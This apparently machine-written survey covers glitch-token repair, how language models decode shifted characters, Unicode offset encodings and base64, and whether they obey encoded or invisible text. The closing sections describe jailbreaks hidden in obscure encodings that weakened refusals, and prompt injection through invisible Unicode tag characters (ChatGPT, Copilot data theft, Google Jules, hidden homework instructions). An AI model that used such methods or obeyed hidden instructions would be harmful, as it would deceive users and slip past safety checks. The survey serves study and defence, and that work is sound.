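3. A split must pass three check tests, one for each skill. It then gets a score based on twelve further prompts, four for each skill.
4. The split with the highest score must pass another four prompts. If it fails any of them, the glitch token stays as it is, and the program doesn't try the runner-up.

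The score in the third step rewards a split $p$ of a glitch token $g$ for the failures it fixes, and penalizes it for new failures and extra tokens:

$$U(g,p) = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{m} - \kappa\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - \lambda\,\frac{\Delta}{B}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts, 12, and $m_+$ is the number the model passed with the original token. $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of failed prompts that now pass, $N_{\text{reg}}$ is the number of passed prompts that now fail, and $\Delta$ is the number of added tokens. The limit $B$ is 8, and the weights are $\kappa = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.02$.

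Suppose the model passes 4 of the 12 prompts with the original token. A split that fixes 6 of the 8 failures and adds two tokens scores $6/12 - 0.02 \cdot 2/8 = 0.495$. If the split also breaks one of the four prompts the model used to pass, the score drops by $2 \cdot 1/4 = 0.5$ to $-0.005$. The program accepts only scores above 0.05, so it would reject this split despite a net gain of five correct answers.

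When someone uses the model, the tokenizer runs as usual, and a small program then replaces each glitch token that has an entry in the table. The text stays the same, byte for byte, and `Infrastructure` is still a single token.

Tang and colleagues compared the four methods on ten models, using the three-task definition of a glitch token:

| Method | What it changes | What it can add about the string | Glitch tokens fixed |
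|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Values in later feed-forward blocks | Nothing | 24.63% |
| GlitchEdit | The token's vector | Very little, through the choice of mixture | 58.39% |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a trained branch | The correct answers | 70.73% |
| GlitchPatch | The tokens that spell the string | Its spelling, in readable pieces | 85.10% |

GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner did worse in this comparison than in their developers' own tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, Fan and colleagues reported a repair rate of 95.09 percent for GlitchCleaner, but here it was 68.07 percent. The spelling and counting tests explain little of the gap, since GlitchCleaner averages only 68.3 percent on tokens that fail repetition. Its branch may have learned to answer particular prompts. The comparison also comes from the developers of a competing method, so the ranking needs an independent check.

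### Reading a string and knowing what it means

Re-splitting works without changing any weights, so the model must already have had the skills it uses on the new tokens. This is good evidence that the original token was at fault. Yang and colleagues found that models internally rebuilt between 51.1 and 96.8 percent of ordinary tokens from single characters, depending on the model and the dataset, which probably explains how re-splitting works.

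But a model doesn't need to know what a string means to repeat it, spell it or count its letters. GPT-J repeated nonsense strings without a mistake. If a split turns an unreadable token into familiar pieces, the model can copy them even if it has never seen the string. The 85.10 percent therefore measures how often the model could read the string once it had better tokens, not how often it knew the string.

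Re-splitting a name may also help the model output it. The model can copy the pieces one by one instead of producing the glitch token, whose output score training may have lowered. The model may therefore have been able to read some of the repaired tokens all along and only had trouble producing them.

Questions about the things that the strings name are a better test of knowledge. Tang and colleagues ran their three realistic tasks again after the repair:

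| Task | Original tokens | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|
| Give a relevant answer about something whose name contains the token | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Copy a sentence exactly | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Use the name correctly in code | 52.6% | 68.3% |
| Average | 45.2% | 67.8% |

The gain of 25.6 points on the questions is the best evidence that the model often had the knowledge. GlitchPatch chose its splits by testing repetition, spelling and counting, so it could not have selected for facts about the named thing. But the judge, another language model, decided only whether an answer was relevant to the named thing. A model that reads "BufferedWriter" in pieces could give a relevant answer by inferring from those words that the thing writes something. Showing knowledge would require questions about facts that the name doesn't reveal.

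Tang and colleagues also measured how well models predict the 32 tokens that follow a glitch token in a passage. After the repair, the prediction loss on those tokens fell by an average of 3.8 percent. The new pieces thus provided useful information that the single token had not. The effect is small, perhaps because the rest of the passage already contains much of the information needed for the prediction.

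It isn't clear what knowing the string would mean when the string is a fragment. "Infrastructure" has a meaning, but "rastructure" is only part of that word. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models often form an internal representation of the beginning of a word before they complete the word, and uses these representations to create new vocabulary entries. So a model can recognize part of a word without having a token for it. But this finding is about the beginnings of words, and many glitch tokens are endings.

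### Why a failed repair doesn't show ignorance

On Qwen3.8-27B, GlitchPatch fixed 25,770 of 29,451 glitch tokens. Most of the other 12.5 percent failed for reasons other than the model not knowing the string. 5.00 percent of the glitch tokens had no alternative split within the length limit, so the method can't test whether the model knows them. Most of these are short units or single bytes, and a single byte can't be spelled with anything smaller.

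The remaining 7.50 percent did have an alternative. For 5.6 percent of all glitch tokens, the best split improved the model's answers too little to pass the threshold. When Tang and colleagues lowered the threshold to zero, the share of repaired tokens rose from 87.50 to 90.23 percent, so the strict threshold caused some of the failures. Another 1.7 percent received a replacement but failed the final test, and about 0.1 percent failed the confirmation step.

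The last 0.1 percent, or roughly 30 tokens, failed all twelve prompts in their original form. GlitchPatch skips these because it would have nothing to compare new failures with ($m_+$ is zero, and the score divides by it). They may well include the tokens with the least informative vectors, which the argument for meaninglessness depends on. A high repair rate over the whole set is therefore very little evidence about them.

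The choice of split also matters. Simple rules, such as always using the two parts from the last merge or always using single characters, fixed only about 32 to 54 percent of glitch tokens in three models. Almost any sensible split should have worked if a bad vector were the only obstacle. On Qwen3.8, testing just the top-ranked split fixed 71.83 percent, compared with 87.50 percent when the program could choose among eight. Some of that gain may be luck, because trying more splits makes it more likely that one will do well on the tests by chance. The final test used new wording, which limits this problem, but it covered the same three skills the program had used to choose a split.

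A model may fail a test under the simple rules even if it learned the word in training. Qwen3.8 surely learned "infrastructure", yet it failed a test when the word was split into three unfamiliar pieces. To find out how much of the failure is due to splitting alone, we would need to split ordinary tokens by the same rules and give the model the same tests.

### Making a known word unreadable

Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025) ran the reverse experiment in *Token Distillation*, a study of how to add vocabulary to a finished model, by giving bad vectors to words that their models knew. They chose words that the models normally read in several pieces, such as "palatable" (`_pal`, `at`, `able`), and gave each a single new token with a random vector. On medical question sets in which the chosen words were frequent, average accuracy across eight models fell from 66.5 to 57.5 percent. The models'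 other weights were unchanged, so a bad vector is enough to cause failures on words that a model knows.

They then froze the model and trained only the new vector $e$, so that the single token would affect the rest of the text in the same way as the pieces had:

$$\min_{e}\;\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\big\|H_e(i)-H(j)\big\|^2.$$

$H(j)$ is the model's last-layer vector at a later position when it reads the word in pieces, and $H_e(i)$ is the vector at the matching position when it reads the new token. $M$ is the set of matching positions, and the training averages the difference between the two vectors over up to 25 short text samples per word. The learned vectors raised accuracy to 64.6 percent, recovering about four fifths of the loss. Averaging the vectors of the pieces gave 60.8 percent. This is consistent with much of a word's meaning coming from how the layers combine its pieces.

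This method separates how the model processes a token as input from how it produces the token as output, since it trains only the token's input vector. But the researchers used it on new tokens for known words, so the results show that a bad input vector can cause such failures, not that it causes the failures of existing glitch tokens.

### An experiment that would settle it

An experimenter could apply the same method to real glitch tokens, starting with a model whose training data are public, such as OLMo, and counting separately how often each string and each token occurred. The two counts can differ greatly, because every "Infrastructure" in the data contains the string "rastructure" but not necessarily the token. The experimenter would then ask the model about facts that the name itself doesn't give away, presenting the name once as the original glitch token, once as familiar pieces,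 and once as a single token with a newly learned vector.

| Form of the name | If the model knows the string but can't read the vector | If the model doesn't know the string |
|---|---|---|
| Original glitch token | Wrong | Wrong |
| Familiar pieces | Right | Wrong |
| Single token with a learned vector | Right | Wrong |

If the pieces worked and the learned vector didn't, the fault might lie in representing the string as one vector or in how that vector was trained. Learning vectors for ordinary words too would help distinguish these two causes. The experiment also needs ordinary names about as frequent in the training data as the strings being tested, to estimate how many facts the model should know, and invented names, to estimate how many it can guess. The texts used to learn the vectors should contain none of the facts in the questions.

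Another check would not require asking the model questions. Kaplan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors of Llama 2 7B to distinguish real words from non-words made of shuffled word pieces. Its accuracy reached 89 percent with the vector at the last piece, but only 61 percent with the vector at the piece before, so it was responding to complete words rather than just common sequences. Applied to glitch strings written in familiar pieces, such a classifier could indicate whether the model recognizes a string even when it can't answer a question about it.

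## How models read shifted characters and base64

Shifted text may consist entirely of familiar tokens that spell the wrong characters, whereas a glitch token represents a whole string with one badly trained vector. The Caesar cipher, the classic example of shifted text, moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and continues from z back to a. With a shift of 13, usually called ROT13, "hello" becomes "uryyb". A byte-offset encoding adds a constant to each character's code without wrapping around, so a large constant turns English letters into characters of another script or into unassigned Unicode codes.

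A model that reads shifted characters or base64 may be recalling a format it saw in training, or it may be working out the rule from the text itself. Only the second ability would extend to encodings that nobody has used before.

### Common and rare shifts

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 a hundred encoded sentences for every shift from 1 to 25. Each prompt named the shift and included a worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of the sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but only 2 percent with a shift of 2. The only other shift it handled was 13, known as ROT13, where it decoded about half. GPT-3.5 decoded 21 percent of the ROT13 sentences and had no success with any other shift.

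Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are also the most common in C4, a large collection of web text. People use a shift of 1 as the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums conventionally use 13, known as ROT13. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common than a shift of 12, though it is no easier to decode.

GPT-4's wrong answers were often fluent sentences. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Even with a cipher it could often decode, its accuracy fell from 51 percent on ordinary sentences to 13 percent when the correct answer was an improbable sequence of words. Some of its correct answers on ordinary sentences may therefore have been guesses from a few decoded letters.

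These results are dated, but small models still favour certain shifts. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random letters and asked which shift had produced the text. No answer was better than any other, yet each model consistently preferred some shifts. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one shift, which the researchers suspect reflects Caesar's use of a shift of 3. A model that answers 3 may be making its usual guess rather than inferring the shift, so a test of inference needs shifts that the model doesn't already prefer.

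### One phrase in 4,342 encodings

*À la recherche du sens perdu* (Erziev, 2025) tested a much larger family of encodings on 14 models. Each encoding adds a fixed multiple of 256 to every character's code point, which keeps the original code as the last eight bits of the new one. One of them, for example, turns English text into Byzantine musical symbols. Excluding invalid cases, there are 4,342 encodings, of which 6 produce two-byte characters, 240 produce three-byte characters and 4,096 produce four-byte characters.

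The test phrase was "say abracadabra". Each model received it once by itself and once after the plain English word "decipher". A program split the reply into words and counted a success if any word was within three single-character edits of "abracadabra". This accepts near misses such as "sabracadabra", but a manual check found no false positives. The counts are probably too low because each prompt was tried only once.

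| Model | Encodings tried | Understood alone | Understood after "decipher" | Three-byte encodings understood after "decipher" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,342 | 301 | 1,299 | 22.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4,342 | 90 | 449 | 6.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 4,342 | 177 | 277 | 13.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 4,342 | 93 | 144 | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4,342 | 24 | 41 | 0.8% |
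| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,445 | 9 | 29 | 1.3% |
| o1-mini | 990 | 5 | 16 | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4,342 | 3 | 15 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1,416 | 14 | 13 | 1.3% |
| GigaChat-Max | 766 | 2 | 4 | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 1,246 | 2 | 3 | 0.8% |

The three smallest models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, understood none of the encodings. The table of counts repeats Llama's numbers for one of them, Vikhr, but the table of rates lists only zeros for it. Cost and rate limits kept Erziev from trying every encoding on some models, so the last column gives the fairest comparison.

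Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this with its reasoning mode switched off. Adding the word "decipher" to the prompt more than quadrupled its successes, so it could read about a thousand encodings that it didn't read, or didn't act on, without that word. The judge doesn't distinguish decoding an instruction from following it, because a model that only writes out "say abracadabra" also passes.

A model might recognize "abracadabra" from its distinctive pattern of repeated letters, which any cipher that replaces each letter consistently preserves. A variant of the experiment helps to rule this out. Erziev moved the bits of the original code from the end of the new character to the beginning, which also preserves the pattern. When he tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two- and three-byte characters, the model understood 0.9 percent.

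The successful case in that variant multiplies each code by 256, so "a" becomes the Chinese character 愀 (U+6100). The same substitution happens by accident in real files when software reads UTF-16, a Unicode encoding that uses two bytes for most characters, with the two bytes in the wrong order. The model may therefore have recognized a familiar kind of corrupted text. The variant is an imperfect control because all the three-byte versions turn lower-case letters into Chinese characters, many of which have their own tokens and meanings, and those meanings could interfere.

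### How far the models agree

According to Erziev, different models understood quite different encodings, even within the Claude family. The overlap table gives that impression because its cells count the encodings that one model understood and another did not. Without the extra word, Claude 3.5 Haiku understood 90 encodings and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet understood 93. They had 30 in common, since Sonnet missed 60 of Haiku's and Haiku missed 63 of Sonnet's.

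The table shows a lot of agreement between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood 65 of the 90 encodings that Haiku understood, and 128 of the 177 that the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet understood. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and Haiku's successes were unrelated, we would expect an overlap of about $90 \times 301/4{,}342 \approx 6$. The table exaggerates the differences for models that received only some of the encodings, because it counts the ones they never received as misses.

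A second overlap table seems to count every encoding that a model understood in either run. By that count, Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood 47 of the 49 encodings that Qwen2.5 understood and 23 of Llama's 30, but only 8 of GPT-4o's 19. Claude understood 30 percent of all the encodings, so its overlap with GPT-4o is close to chance. Its overlap with Qwen and Llama is much harder to explain by chance, which suggests that some encodings are inherently easier to understand.

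### Why an offset of 118,784 is easy

*Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025), a blog post prompted by Erziev's results, measures how well models decode text at different offsets. It tests six messages per offset. The prompt doesn't name the offset and tells the model to reply with only the decoded message, so the model can't reason in writing first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet inferred small offsets correctly, but its success rate fell as the offsets moved away from zero. At 118,784, the offset that shifts text into Byzantine music notation, it decoded the messages almost perfectly.

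This would be very surprising if the model had to subtract 118,784 from each code. The number can hardly be common in training data as a cipher offset. But the model receives UTF-8 bytes, often as separate tokens, and in those bytes the encoding looks much simpler:

| Character | Code | Code plus 118,784 | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 97 | U+1D061 | F0 9D 81 A1 |
| b | 98 | U+1D062 | F0 9D 81 A2 |
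| z | 122 | U+1D07A | F0 9D 81 BA |
| A | 65 | U+1D041 | F0 9D 81 81 |
| space | 32 | U+1D020 | F0 9D 80 A0 |
| ! | 33 | U+1D021 | F0 9D 80 A1 |

Every letter begins with the same three bytes, and only the last byte changes. That last byte consists of the bits 10 followed by the last six bits of the code point. Since 118,784 is a multiple of 64 ($64 \times 1{,}856$), adding it leaves those six bits as they were. Codes from 64 to 127 include all the English letters. For such a code $c$, the last six bits are worth $c-64$, and the leading 10 adds 128, so

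$$\text{last byte} = 128 + (c-64) = c+64.$$

For "a" this gives $97+64=161$, or A1 in hexadecimal. The offset cancels out, so each letter has the same final byte after any shift by a multiple of 64, as long as the result is a valid character of more than one byte. This applies to all of Erziev's main encodings and to the invisible tag characters that Unicode provides as copies of ASCII. Spaces, digits and most punctuation have codes below 64, so their final byte is the code plus 128. An exclamation mark therefore also ends in A1, and only the byte before it differs from that of "a".

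So a model can read Byzantine notation without arithmetic on large numbers. It needs to ignore a repeated prefix and treat 26 byte tokens as the letters a to z.

### Two other explanations

*Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* first reports that OpenAI's o200k tokenizer, which GPT-4o uses, splits most of the shifted characters into three tokens. The first two are always 43,120 and 223, and the third is 94 for the shifted "a", 95 for the shifted "b" and so on. Adding one to the character's code therefore adds one to the third token's number.

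But a token's number is only the position of its row in the embedding matrix. If we renumbered the vocabulary and moved the rows to match, the model would behave exactly as before. The post acknowledges this and treats the pattern as only a hint. It suggests that tokens with neighbouring numbers might also have similar vectors, which would need checking.

The pattern in the token numbers has a gap at "m". The final byte of the shifted "m" is AD, and o200k stores the token for that byte elsewhere in its list. If token numbers mattered, GPT-4o should have particular trouble with "m". The UTF-8 bytes have no gap there, because AD is hexadecimal for $109+64$, the ASCII code of "m" plus 64, and the other letters follow the same rule.

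In an update to the post, Daniel Paleka notes that the bytes A1 to BA are 64 higher than the codes of a to z. He suggests that the model might know the values of its byte tokens and treat the two tokens before them like a control key. The offset is correct, but UTF-8 explains it without a control key, because the format adds 128 and removes the bit worth 64, for a net increase of 64.

The UTF-8 account could also explain why decoding stops working when the offset is one or two larger, which the post describes as odd. GPT-4o keeps some ability when the offset is one larger. With an offset of 118,785, the encoding of "a" ends in A2, the byte that would normally mark "b". A model that relies on the final bytes would then get input resembling text with a Caesar shift of 1, which GPT-4 could already decode in 2023.

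One remaining problem is how a model learns to connect the byte A1 with the letter "a". Chinese and Japanese text sometimes contains Latin letters as wide as a Chinese character, and the UTF-8 encodings of the wide capitals A to Z end in the bytes A1 to BA. A model that received these letters as bytes could have learned the connection from them, apart from the difference in case. But tokenizers may encode each wide letter as a single token instead, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

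Models may also learn little about the numerical order of byte values without help. In *Back to Bytes*, Moryossef, Meister and colleagues (2025) added each byte's bits to its embedding and found that language models trained faster. This suggests that the bit structure is useful and that ordinary embeddings don't supply it at the start of training.

The other problem with this explanation is that all 4,342 encodings preserve the final bytes, yet the best model understood only 30 percent of them. Tokenization probably accounts for part of this. If a character has its own token, the model doesn't receive its last byte separately. The smallest two-byte shift turns "a" into "š", a letter in Czech and several other languages, and no model understood any two-byte encoding without the word "decipher". In other ranges, the tokenizer may merge the last byte with the one before it. Researchers could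 check this for Qwen2.5 and Llama, but not for Claude, whose tokenizer isn't public.

### Looking for the mechanism

As far as is known, no one has traced the circuit that reads shifted characters. Erziev guesses that models read them the way they read "a!b!r!a!", by discarding the repeated filler and then guessing a substitution, but calls this pure speculation. The characters' UTF-8 bytes make the guess more plausible, because they repeat a prefix that could act as the filler.

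The closest work concerns ordinary ciphers. Gross, Kaya and colleagues, in *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, applied the unembedding matrix to the middle layers of three small open models, a method called the logit lens. When the models translated a cipher into English, the whole English word appeared at once, not letter by letter. When Llama 3.1 8B translated English into Leetspeak, which writes "water" as "w4t3r", the English word appeared by layers 22 to 24 of 32. The model began to break the word up around layer 28 and replaced its letters only in the last two layers. When Gemma 2 9B produced base64, the English word never appeared.

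The researchers also tried to push Llama models towards particular ciphers by adding a vector to their internal states. They computed one vector from text with a shift of 7 and another from text with a shift of 21. On prompts that asked for a cipher or for a word matching a definition, the 3-billion-parameter model mostly wrote ROT13 with either vector. A model with a general ability to shift letters by any amount should not default to 13.

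Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT13 and recovered English from its later layers with the same lens. These studies locate the decoded word but don't explain how the model converts one letter to another. *ALICE* (2025) comes closer to explaining this for a small transformer built to solve cryptograms, by decoding its output after each layer and tracking how the error rate changes. Taking the same measurements on a general model would be a reasonable start to explaining how it converts letters.

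### Base64 as a familiar format

Base64 takes three bytes at a time and rewrites their 24 bits as four groups of six. Each group is a number from 0 to 63, which stands for one of 64 printable characters. The word "cat" works out as follows:

```
Letters:      c         a         t
Bytes:     01100011  01100001  01110100
Regrouped: 011000  110110  000101  110100
Numbers:     24      54       5      52
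Base64:       Y       2       F       0
```

Base64 encodes a letter differently depending on where it falls within a group of three characters, whereas a Caesar cipher always gives it the same substitute. Adding a space before "cat" changes the code from `Y2F0` to `IGNhdA==`, where the equals signs fill up the last group. A model that had memorized only the first version would not recognize the second.

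By contrast, models get plenty of practice with base64. *LLMs Understand Base64*, a blog post, argues that models learn the format because it helps them predict the many web pages that contain it. They have probably had no such practice with Byzantine musical notation, since hardly anyone writes English in it. Success with base64 is therefore weaker evidence about how models handle unfamiliar input, but it does show how far they can extend a rule they have practised.

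*Base64Bench*, a benchmark from October 2025, tests how well models encode and decode base64 without tools or written reasoning. It uses 34 types of text, from common words to random keys, with 50 examples of each. The best two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, gave perfect answers 75.9 and 73.7 percent of the time, and GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting did so 65.8 percent of the time. Most models were better at decoding than encoding. Several newer Claude models are missing from the results because they refused the task or set off safety filters.

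Small models handled some common words but failed on random characters, which suggests that they had memorized the words. Larger models could also handle random characters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded 58 percent of random strings about 130 characters long, and encoded 42 percent. If errors are independent, the decoding accuracy is about $0.58^{1/130} \approx 0.996$ per character. At that rate, a model would get a 1,700-character key right less than once in a thousand attempts, so the failures on very long strings don't show that the method breaks down there.

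A model that can decode random strings isn't relying on memorized words, but it may still have memorized a table of small pieces. Base64 encodes three bytes at a time, and there are only $62^3 = 238{,}328$ groups of three letters and digits. Each base64 character depends on at most two of the three bytes, so even smaller tables would be enough. For a task this regular, a complete set of small lookups is hard to distinguish from an algorithm, since both would work on new text.

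### Results with and without reasoning

Newer models do well on short base64 messages. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) included a check in which three small commercial models, given the rule, had to find a plain base64 string in an ordinary-looking text and decode it. The judge ignored case and non-letter characters, so the scoring was less strict than in *Base64Bench*.

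Whether a model can reason in writing matters more for ciphers. Gross and colleagues told their models not to think and asked them to write 15 common words in each cipher, under two kinds of prompt. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Mismatched-Generalization*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) encouraged models to reason step by step and asked them to decode 501 passages without naming the cipher.

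| Study | Task | Written reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Base64Bench* | Encode and decode 1,700 strings in base64 | No, or minimal | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 75.9%, GPT-5 65.8% |
| Tailor and colleagues | Decode 87 messages in base64 | Not specified | Claude Haiku 4.5 86, GPT-5.4-mini 87, Gemini 3.5 Flash 87 |
| Gross and colleagues | Write common words in base64 | No | GPT-5 30 of 30, Gemma 2 9B 16, Qwen3 8B 1, Llama 3.1 8B 0 |
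| Gross and colleagues | Write common words with a shift of 3 | No | GPT-5 30 of 30, Qwen3 8B 12, Gemma 2 9B 0, Llama 3.1 8B 0 |
| Maskey and colleagues | Decode passages with a shift of 3 | Yes | Claude 3.5 98%, GPT-4o 66%, GPT-4o mini 41% |

The rows don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models and tasks differ and no study here runs the same model on the same texts with reasoning on and off. Maskey and colleagues do show that reasoning didn't make the models of that time into general codebreakers. No model exactly decoded more than about 1 percent of the passages in the Vigenère cipher, which changes the shift from letter to letter according to a keyword. Claude 3.5 scored 92 percent on Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, while GPT-4o scored 12 percent.

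Erziev did not test reasoning models systematically but noticed that they were extremely good at the Unicode encodings. DeepSeek-R1 suggested in its written reasoning that the text was a substitution cipher, then solved it. *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026) reports a 94.2 percent success rate for GPT-6-Sol on Caesar text, but the model had instructions for decrypting the cipher.

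In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent one ROT13 message to several chat services in April 2026, asking them to call the user Christopher if they could understand it. OpenAI's Instant 5.2, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro all did. Sweigart presents this as proof that even models without deep thinking can read the cipher, but all three showed some reasoning before they answered. DeepSeek reasoned for 21 seconds, working through the message letter by letter. In places it guessed a word, such as "UNDERSTAND", before checking its letters, so it seems to have mixed recall with calculation.

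The fourth model, Claude Opus 4.6, never answered because a safety filter paused the chat. Sweigart switched to Claude Sonnet 4, which also could not respond. Anthropic warns on its help page that base64 and other cipher-like text can trigger its filters. A blocked chat does not show whether the model could have read the message, so counting blocked chats as failures will underestimate the model's ability to read encoded text.

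### Recall or inference

GPT-4 succeeded with shifts of 1, 3 and 13 because it recalled a known format. A shift of 3 is arithmetically no easier than a shift of 2. Small models that can write common words in base64, but not random strings, also seem to be recalling examples. GPT-5's perfect scores on common words don't show whether it recalls examples or applies the rule, because words like "water" and "table" may well occur in ROT13 or base64 in its training data.

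A model can't have seen a random base64 string before, so it decodes the string by applying a rule it learned in training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went slightly further with small character offsets, because it also had to infer the offset from a short message. But it may have been choosing from a limited set of shifts it already knew, which would explain why it did worse as the offsets grew.

The bytes suggest that a relatively modest ability explains even Byzantine notation, which looks like the most impressive case of inference. The model needs one correspondence between bytes and letters, which it can reuse in any block where the final bytes stay the same. This still goes beyond recalling a format, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it in more than a thousand ranges and is very unlikely to have seen English text in all of them.

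There is much less evidence that models can infer an entirely new rule. Without written reasoning, models almost always failed on the variant with moved bits. *Rashid* (2026) describes a similar failure with an unfamiliar letter cipher applied to texts in several languages. The model had example translations and word meanings, but it consistently misidentified Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French texts as English. It relied on the supplied meanings to translate the texts instead of decoding them.

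Testing a few more offsets near 118,784 would help to separate these abilities:

| Offset | Final byte of "a" | If the model goes by final bytes | If it recalls this one block | If it can undo any offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118,784 | A1 | Right | Right | Right |
| 118,785 | A2 | Partly right, as a Caesar shift of 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 118,791 | A8 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 118,848 | A1 | Right | Wrong | Right |

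The reported failures at slightly larger offsets are evidence against a general ability to undo any offset. The most informative offset to test is 118,848, 64 higher than the original. It keeps every letter's final byte but changes the byte before it. Erziev's encodings don't include it because it isn't a multiple of 256. The test messages should include random letters as well as sentences, so that a model can't fill gaps by guessing the likely word.

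An open model would allow a more direct test. Qwen2.5 32B understood 24 encodings without any hint, and its tokenizer is public. An experimenter could give it two messages that differ in one letter, copy the internal vector at that letter's final byte from one run into the other, and check whether the decoded letter changes. Repeating this at each layer would show where the model turns the byte into a letter. The experimenter could then copy in vectors from a different Unicode block to see whether the model uses the same mechanism for every block.

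## Whether unfamiliar input is ignored or obeyed

A model that can decode English written in Byzantine musical symbols won't necessarily follow instructions written that way. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the status of text can depend on the task, using a hypothetical document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is material to summarize if the user asked for a summary, but a command if the user asked the model to carry out the document's instructions.

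Encoded text adds two steps before that one. The model has to be able to decode the text, and it has to do so when nobody asked. The chance that it obeys is therefore a product,

$$P(\text{obeyed}) = d \cdot u \cdot a,$$

where $d$ is the chance that the model decodes the text on request, $u$ the chance that a model able to decode it does so unasked, and $a$ the chance that it then acts on the result. A model that obeys 5 percent of encoded instructions may be a poor decoder that obeys everything it reads, or an excellent decoder that hardly ever obeys.

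For a single untrained token, $d$ is practically zero, so the model has no instruction to obey. Instruction-tuned models follow requests split into familiar tokens in an unusual way, though less accurately. The dispute is over whether models ignore or obey encoded text.

### An encoded request with nothing else to do

When Erziev sent Claude 3.7 Sonnet only the encoded phrase, without the word "decipher", the model still understood about 300 encodings, so it decodes some text without being asked. Models therefore don't always ignore input in a format they rarely saw in training.

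The test doesn't show that the models would obey the same request elsewhere. The encoded phrase was the whole message, it appeared in the user's turn, where instructions normally come from, and the model had no other task. A person sent only a line of cipher would probably try to solve it too. Because decoding the phrase was enough to count as a success, the test also provides little evidence about $a$.

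Erziev took requests that models normally refuse, wrote them in encodings each model had already deciphered, and added wording that pushed the model to comply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave at least one harmful answer to 9 percent of 100 requests, with up to 50 attempts at each. GPT-4o did so for 10 percent of 30 requests in up to 10 attempts, and GPT-4o mini for 40 percent in up to 3. Earlier studies had put the rate for the unencoded requests at 0 to 1 percent. The encoding and the added wording weakened the refusals, but the two larger models still gave no harmful answer to most requests. They may have failed to decode some of these, since a model that can read a two-word phrase can't always read a longer text.

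### Text that readers can't see

Unicode's tag characters are the best-studied case. Each one copies a printable ASCII character, and its code is the original's plus 917,504 (E0000 in hexadecimal). Unicode introduced them to label the language of a text and later reused them in some emojis. Software that doesn't support them should display nothing. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* links to a file that contains the blog's name in tag characters between two square brackets. A browser that follows the standard displays only the brackets, but several readers saw gibberish because their software guessed the file's encoding wrong.

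A model receives these characters like any others. Each letter keeps the final byte it has in Byzantine notation, so the model can read both the same way.

In January 2024, Riley Goodside published a harmless-looking text containing an instruction, written in invisible characters, that made ChatGPT call the image generator DALL-E. The security researcher Johann Rehberger described the case in Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* and suspected that the models' training data had included such characters. By October, journalists were reporting that GPT-4 and Claude Opus could also read them, according to Language Log. By then, Microsoft had fixed a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let attackers use the characters to steal data. These demonstrations show that models can follow instructions in invisible text, but they don't measure how often this happens.

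According to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, Google's Gemini models did not often follow instructions written in invisible Unicode tag characters until version 2.5, in 2025. Rehberger reported the problem in Jules, a coding agent built on Gemini, in May of that year and found it still unfixed after the product's general release.

### Hidden instructions in homework

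The broadest comparison of models comes from *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026), which presents a tool for teachers. The researchers appended an invisible instruction to assignments that students might paste into a chatbot. The instruction told the model to begin with a reminder about academic honesty and end with a fixed code phrase. Each model received each of four assignments three times.

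| Models | Do the tag characters reach the model? | Replies with the code phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, 3.5 and 4; GPT-4, 4o and 4 Turbo; Gemini 1.5, 2 and 3.x Pro; Grok 4 Fast; Qwen3 235B | Yes | All |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1; Codestral | Yes | 1–49% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Yes | None |
| Latest GPT-5 models; Llama 3; Llama 4 Scout; Mistral Large and Medium | No | None |

Unlike Erziev's phrase, this instruction competed with a visible task, and many models followed the instruction and also did the task. The ratings are rough, because they combine the trials with other people's public reports, and twelve trials leave a wide margin of error. A model that complies in all twelve could have a true compliance rate as low as 78 percent, and one that never complies could have a rate as high as 22 percent (with 95 percent confidence, if the trials are independent). The top rating for Gemini 1.5 and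 2 is also hard to reconcile with Rehberger's account of when Gemini started to comply.

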